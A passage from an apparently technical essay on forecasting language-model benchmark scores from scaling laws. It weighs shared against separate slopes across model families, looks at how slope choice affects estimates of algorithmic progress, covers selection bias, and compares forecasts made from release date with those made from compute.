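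They also held out the largest size, 134 million parameters, and the shared and free versions predicted it about equally well. So even with hundreds of runs, the experiment lacked the data to choose between them. Forecasters have far less data from released families.

### When the true slopes differ

The ±2.7σ interval is right only if the slopes are equal. Suppose instead that the true slopes vary between families with standard deviation τ per tenfold increase in compute. With F families that cover similar ranges, the two methods estimate one family's slope with these error variances:

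separate fit: σ²/Sxx

shared slope: σ²/(F·Sxx) + τ²(1 − 1/F)

Sharing averages away most of the noise but adds the family's own departure from the average. Setting the two expressions equal, F cancels, and what remains is

τ = σ/√Sxx

On average, sharing gives a smaller error than separate fits only when τ is below this break-even value. For Llama 3.1 the break-even is 0.82σ. If σ is 0.1, that is a τ of 0.082, or about 10% of a slope of 0.79. Llama 2 covers a narrower range of compute, so its break-even is higher, at 0.136, or 17% of the slope.

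The distance to the target multiplies both slope errors, so it drops out of the rule, and a longer extrapolation is no special reason to switch methods. But a poor choice adds more error the longer the extrapolation. The next table gives standard errors in logits at 10^27 FLOP for one of ten families like Llama 3.1, with σ = 0.1. The partial pooling column assumes τ is known.

| Spread of true slopes (τ) | Separate fit | Shared slope | Partial pooling |
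|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.082 (break-even) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

A τ of 0.03 is 4% of the slope. Controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues found differences of this size between ordinary Transformers. If released families were this similar, sharing would clearly be better. But released families also differ in tokens per parameter, post-training and test preparation, which all raise τ, and 0.2 is not an extreme value for a specialised benchmark.

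With τ at 0.2, the shared slope also makes the forecast intervals too narrow, even though the families' departures from the common slope inflate the estimate of σ and so widen the intervals somewhat. An interval labelled 95% would contain the true score about three-quarters of the time at 10^27 FLOP, and less often at 10^28.

### Choosing with real families

The textbook way to check for equal slopes is to fit the families both ways and see how much the shared slope increases the squared errors. Let R be the sum of squared errors and n the total number of models. The test statistic is

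[(R_shared − R_separate)/(F − 1)] / [R_separate/(n − 2F)]

If the slopes are equal, this ratio is usually near 1. With ten families of three models each, it has to exceed 3.02 for the usual 5% test to reject equality. At the break-even τ, variation in the slopes doubles the numerator on average, but the test detects the difference only about 27% of the time. With three families of three models, it does so about 12% of the time. With ten families and a τ of 0.2, the detection rate is close to 90%, so the test can detect a large spread in slopes if there are enough families.

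A result of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that sharing is safe. Slopes can also differ and still be worth sharing, so for forecasting it is more useful to estimate τ and compare it with σ/√Sxx than to test whether τ is exactly zero, although the estimate will be rough with few families.

Holding out each family's largest model tests prediction directly. For Llama 3.1, predicting the 405B from the 8B and 70B with a separate fit has a standard error of 2.24σ, almost the same as predicting 10^27 FLOP from all three, so the test is about as hard as the real forecast. But the test is biased toward sharing, because removing the 405B lowers Sxx to 0.44 and raises the break-even τ from 0.82σ to 1.5σ. If the true τ lies between those two values, the shared slope will tend to predict the held-out model better than a separate fit does, but the 10^27 FLOP result worse. The test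 should use errors from many families, since one family's result is mostly noise.

Refitting the shared slope with one family left out at a time shows whether it reflects the group or just one family. If leaving out one family changes the forecast substantially, the forecast interval should be wide enough to cover the change.

Partial pooling does at least as well as either alternative at every τ in the table, but only because τ is known there. With only a few families, repeating the forecast for several plausible values of τ is safer.

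Forecasters can publish the forecast under both choices with almost no extra work. Suppose a family's own slope is 1.0 and the shared slope is 0.8. At 10^27 FLOP the two forecasts are 0.45 logits apart, for example 50% and 61%. The choice hardly matters if the reader only needs to know whether the model will pass 40%, but if the threshold is 55%, the reader should know that the answer depends on an assumption about slopes.

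### From a slope to a rate of progress

The choice of slope has a larger effect when a forecaster estimates the compute needed for a given result, because that calculation divides by the slope. Zhao and Ren give 2^(1/α) as the factor by which compute must grow to halve the excess loss, where α is here the exponent on compute. The factor is 49 with an exponent of 0.178 and 87 with an exponent of 0.155.

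A published estimate of algorithmic progress depends on this kind of division. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model has one capability number, each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and a logistic curve turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. This allows models to be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year.

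They relate capability to training compute by

capability = k ln C + b

Here k is the slope and b is the intercept, or "algorithmic quality". They estimated k within Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so that differences between recipes would not affect it, and averaged the three slopes to get 0.168. They then applied this slope to every model, calculated each model's b, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A rise of Δb does as much for capability as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k). The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

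exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

which they report as about six.

If k were a quarter higher and Δb stayed the same, the factor would be 4.1, and if k were a quarter lower it would be 10.6. Even this understates the sensitivity, because Δb depends on k too. Suppose frontier capability rises by g a year while compute grows by a factor of G. Whatever compute does not explain goes to algorithms, so Δb = g − k ln G, and

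exp(Δb/k) = exp(g/k)/G

Ho and colleagues' results for the three separate slopes fit this formula if compute grows about 5.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of five.

| k | Yearly factor if Δb stays at 0.297 | Yearly factor if Δb adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.210 (a quarter higher) | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.168 (their estimate) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.126 (a quarter lower) | 10.6 | 19 |

An error of a quarter is realistic. The slopes are 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with reported factors of 5, 4 and 20 respectively. By the formula above, averaging without Llama 3.1 gives a factor of about 4, without the original Llama about 7, and without Llama 2 about 9. The test for equal slopes would be little help here, because with three families of four models it has about a 16% chance of detecting a spread at the break-even level.

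Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. They say that, to their knowledge, Meta did not distil the smaller models. But Meta did use the 405B to improve them during post-training, which would raise the bottom of the line and flatten it. The fixed number of training tokens probably does not explain the low slope, since on the illustrative loss surface it made Llama 3.1's line steeper than those of its predecessors. The 95% interval they give for each family reflects only the scatter in b over time. Once they allow for uncertainty in k, their range is 1 to 50.

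Their appendix shows what other kinds of pooling would have done:

| Model for capability | k | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| One line through all models, with no date term | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| Average slope within three families, own intercept for each model | 0.168 | 6 |
| One slope for all models, with an intercept that rises steadily over time | about 0.12 | 20 |

The value of k in the last row follows from the reported factor and a yearly gain of 0.37. The line through all models has the upward bias of complete pooling, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a date term should correct this, but compute rises so closely with date that the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

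For capability at 10^27 FLOP, the choice matters less than these factors suggest. Going from Llama 3.1 405B's compute to 10^27 with the same recipe would add 0.39 capability units if k is 0.12 and 0.72 if k is 0.22, a difference of about seven months of frontier progress. If compute and algorithms both keep improving at their past rates, the forecast doesn't depend on k, because a lower return to compute comes with a higher estimate of algorithmic progress and the total is still g. The slope becomes important when compute growth changes. If frontier compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by 0.26 units a year with the Llama 2 slope and by 0.40 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

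### Developers choose their own compute

Even a large dataset with a date term can give the wrong slope, because nobody assigns compute to developers at random. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises this problem with *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and others. That earlier paper fitted a Chinchilla-type law in which the efficiency of parameters and data grows steadily over time, which implies that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms.

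Whitfill lets developers differ. To keep the algebra short, the argument drops the size term and the irreducible loss:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Y is the year, Y₀ is the starting year, β_year is the yearly improvement from better algorithms, and ε is how far a developer is ahead of the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. A regression that leaves out ε converges on

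β̂ = β(1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

where V is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression credits data with some of the benefit of the algorithms. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the errors go the other way.

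The correlation between ln D and ε could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a strong engineering team may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, but a company that is already ahead may see no need to spend more on scale. In simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much developers differ, which has to be assumed in the simulation.

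Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04, and this gap is the evidence for a negative correlation. If selection explains the whole gap, the paper overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the logarithmic rate, so an improvement of 3× a year would become 1.13× a year.

Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. If it did, a developer using ten times as much data as another in the same year would get only about an eighth as much from each token. The 2024 paper attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its data, and Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass. But an author of the 2024 paper calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

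Estimating k within families, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, removes much of this bias. All the sizes in a family come from the same developer at the same time, so ε goes into the intercept. Some bias can remain when ε varies within a family, as it does when a small model learned from a larger one. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its algorithms.

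Another approach avoids estimating a slope in compute by picking a capability level and tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. Each trend is based on so few models that a single release can distort it absurdly. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound over a year to 5^12, or more than 200 million.

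In an online debate over a similar estimate, a critic suspected that the result was largely due to two models with unusually high compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and left the median at about 16-fold. The two models mattered less than the critic had thought, but the method is still fragile because its average and median differ by a factor of three.

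Epoch AI finds that published estimates of algorithmic progress, with their error bars, range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its article gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. It also questions whether a single yearly factor makes sense, because better algorithms may make the scaling-law line steeper, as Gundlach and colleagues found when comparing Transformers with LSTMs. If so, a factor measured at 10^23 FLOP would not apply at 10^27 FLOP.

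### Forecasting from the release date

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses release date instead of compute in its final forecasts, because developers no longer disclose compute for most frontier models. This treats the whole industry as one family, with a slope measured per year that combines growth in compute with improvement in algorithms.

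They compared six methods on 38 models. Each starts from either compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score. One such measure is the first principal component of other benchmark scores, and the other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. They fitted each method to earlier models and tested it on later ones. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

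| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date gave the two best results, even though the compute figures already included a correction for overtrained models. Compute did better in a different test, which used a single curve to predict the scores of all models instead of only those at the frontier. The error in that test was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the date. This makes sense because small and large models come out in the same month, so the date is informative only about developers trying to build the best model they can. Few of the 38 models were at the frontier, so the differences in the table are uncertain.

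Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, since Elo ratings exist for almost every frontier model. For January 2026, they predicted that models would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in a simple setup and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering and which they assume has a maximum score of 1.67, they predicted 0.73 in a simple setup.

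Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results available by then. The higher forecast was about six points above that, which is good for a year ahead and a smaller error than was typical in the forecasters' own tests. The gap between their two forecasts is much larger, at 33 points. The way people run a model can matter more than any plausible disagreement about slopes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% in their simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

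A trend in time also can't account for a change in what drives it. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. A trend was too low again in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The index uses the Rosetta Stone method with a different scale.

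Forecasts from compute fail when the intercept changes between models. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the Rosetta Stone scale despite its smaller training run. A linear forecast from compute with a fixed intercept would have predicted a decline. Neither a shared nor a separate slope could have corrected this error, because the improvement came from the intercept.
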